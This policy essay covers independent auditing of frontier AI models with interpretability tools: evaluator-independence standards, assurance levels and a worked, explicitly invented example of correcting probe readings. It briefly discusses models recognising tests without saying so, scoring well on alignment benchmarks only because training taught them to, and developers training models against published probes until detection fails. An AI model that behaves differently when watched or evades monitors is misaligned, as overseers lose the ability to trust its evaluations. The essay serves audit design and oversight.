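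The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release, which follows from an executive order of June 2, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests use internals, and other auditors can't copy the method.

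Congress is considering binding rules. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation" in the July 2026 text, which its sponsors have since revised. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in early December by the newsletter Transformer, compares the bill with two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

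### Standards for evaluators and for tests

The most developed standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work, including independence from the developer, so it concerns evaluators' relationship with developers more than their choice of tools. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits AEF-1 to Conrad Stosz and colleagues and dates its current version to December 4, 2025. Stosz works at Transluce and two coauthors work at METR, so evaluators helped write the standard for their own independence.

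AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist's questions are too narrow. One is whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points to a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" to the checklist question.

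The standard also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, for example, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake when assessing OpenAI but would not bar the assessment. Bak-Coleman compares these rules with those of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

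The same difficulty would affect a checklist for mechanistic audits. Auditors can easily answer "Did the auditor examine activations?" and "Did the tool detect deception?" in the same way at every company. But the answers are of little use unless the auditor also reports how often the tool finds deception that is known to be there.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published further conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for transparency about methods, findings and access, and asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. For mechanistic audits, disagreement between two qualified tools would be particularly useful evidence, because a fault in one tool might not affect the other.

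Government bodies have mostly standardized the testing process and left the choice of tests open. The *Outline* of a proposed standard for AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so varied and some are immature. NIST's newer draft, open for comment until October 2026, describes four stages an organization can follow to design its own evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

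Ten members, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government AI institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives advice on automated evaluations of language models. The network has not settled how uniform reports should be. Participants in one of its discussions saw a use for report templates but asked how flexible they should be, given the variety of evaluations, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

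### What should auditors have in common?

**A common set of tools.** Nobody prominent seems to be campaigning for every auditor to use the same probe, dictionary or verbalizer. Article 55's reference to standardized tools is the closest thing to official support, but the code of practice leaves the choice of tools open. Sharing tools could still save small auditors the expense of building their own, and developers could not pick an auditor because its tools were unlikely to find anything.

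The technical results count against requiring a single tool for now, because simple adapters worked poorly on some models and the main studies did not test any shared tool on planted behaviours. A regulator that required one tool today would get numbers from every developer without knowing whether they were comparable.

Developers could also train their models against a fixed, published tool until it stopped finding anything. Auditors can respond by keeping some tools private and changing them between audits. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has recommended something similar for test data. It advised evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold sensitive details, partly to keep those details out of training data. But outsiders can't repeat an audit that uses a secret tool. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing how well the tool performed and showing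 the tool to the regulator.

**Common procedures and requirements.** Brundage and colleagues favour a standard process and report but no common instrument. They use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit can support. These levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
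| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels mostly describe how far the auditor depends on the company's honesty, but a mechanistic audit also depends on how good the tool is. An AAL-4 auditor might be certain that every activation came from the deployed model and still miss a hidden behaviour because the probe is poor. Even with an excellent probe, an AAL-1 auditor might be unable to confirm that the activations came from the right model. A report that gave only the assurance level would not show how good the probe was.

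Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Further training of the model, for example, could cause a finding that rests on a probe to lapse.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which the developer makes a specific claim about safety and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. Different evaluators could test the same claim with different tools. However, a developer that chose which claims to make would strongly influence the audit. A regulator could prevent this by writing a minimum set of claims that every developer must address.

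In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to. Cotra still sees a valuable role for outside evaluators, and the warning is only against setting standards too early.

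The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise calls assessment an open technical and policy problem. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

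These warnings are a good reason not to set a pass mark for a model's safety based on its activations. In several tests, access to internal tools did not help auditors at all. The warnings are a weaker reason to delay common records. If auditors at five companies reported how well their tools found planted behaviours, researchers would learn which tools work on which models, evidence that a later standard would need. Common records would also expose weak tools that a regulator might otherwise trust.

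### One claim, two developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers A and B make the same claim about unstated evaluation awareness: the model recognized the test in at most 10% of the test conversations in which it never mentioned a test.

The auditor sends the same prompts to both models, removes every conversation in which the model mentions a test, and keeps the first 1,000 that remain from each. The auditor fits a linear probe for developer A's model. Developer B has already trained an activation verbalizer for its own model and lets the auditor use it.

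Both tools must first qualify on the model they will be used to examine. At each company, someone trains a copy of the model to treat 200 harmless cues as signs that it is being tested, without mentioning the cues. The auditor then applies the tool to 200 conversations that each contain one cue and to 200 realistic conversations that contain none. The regulator accepts a tool that detects at least half of the cues and raises false alarms in no more than 5% of the conversations without cues.

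| Line of the record | Developer A | Developer B | Can it be the same for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 10% | No more than 10% | Yes |
| Access | Activations from all layers, and fine-tuning by the auditor | Activations from one layer; B's staff do the fine-tuning | The minimum can |
| Tool fitted | Linear probe at layer 32 of 64 | B's verbalizer at layer 40 of 60 | No |
| Qualification: cues detected | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | The test and pass mark can, but not the score |
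| Qualification: false alarms | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | The test and pass mark can, but not the score |
| Raw reading | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | No |
| Corrected reading, with 95% range | 8.2% (4.2–12.3%) | 10.3% (6.0–14.7%) | The formula can |
| Conditions that void the result | Changed weights; leaked test prompts; training against the probe | Changed weights; leaked test prompts; a changed verbalizer | The first two can |

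The corrected reading allows for each tool's errors. Let p be the true share of conversations in which the model recognizes the test, s the share of real cases that the tool detects, and f its false alarm rate. The tool should then flag a share

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

because it catches some of the real cases and wrongly flags some of the others. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

This is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%, for A and (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 10.3%, for B. The ranges allow for chance variation in the 1,000 conversations and in both qualification tests.

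A regulator who compared the raw readings with the 10% limit would reject A's claim and accept B's. But B's reading is lower partly because its tool misses more cases. After correction, B's estimate is higher than A's, but the ranges overlap so much that the regulator can't tell which model recognizes tests more often. Both ranges include 10%, so the audit neither confirms nor refutes either claim.

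With ten times as many conversations in every test and the same percentages, A's range would narrow to about 7.0–9.5%, which would support its claim, but B's would be about 9.0–11.7%, which would still leave its claim open. The sensible response to B would be to ask for more evidence, as with banks' risk models that fall in the middle zone.

The ranges also leave out a more serious uncertainty, because they assume that a tool detects natural awareness as often as it detects the planted cues. If B's verbalizer detected only 40% of natural cases instead of 60%, the corrected reading would be (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 15.8%, which is outside B's stated range. The record should therefore describe how the auditor created the qualification cases, so that readers can judge how closely they resemble natural ones.

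Some comparisons between A and B are sound. A regulator can check whether both developers gave the required access, whether both tools passed the same qualification test, and whether each result supports the claim. The regulator can also see that B supplied its own tool and planted its own test cases, and could ask for an independent check of both. It can roughly compare the corrected readings if their ranges are far apart and the qualification cases are equally realistic for both models.

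The regulator shouldn't rank the models by raw readings, by the scores their probes give individual conversations, or by the layers where the tools work best. It also shouldn't treat B's lower qualification score as a fault in B's model, since B's verbalizer may be a worse tool than A's probe.

The EU's code of practice already requires much of this record. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they conducted and scored their evaluations, what access their evaluators had, and under what foreseeable conditions their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. They must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an auditor could add the tool's reading for each one. The main item missing from the code's list is the qualification score. Nobody could have known that B's 8% was no better than A's 12% without that score, and the AI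 Office could ask for it without choosing a tool.
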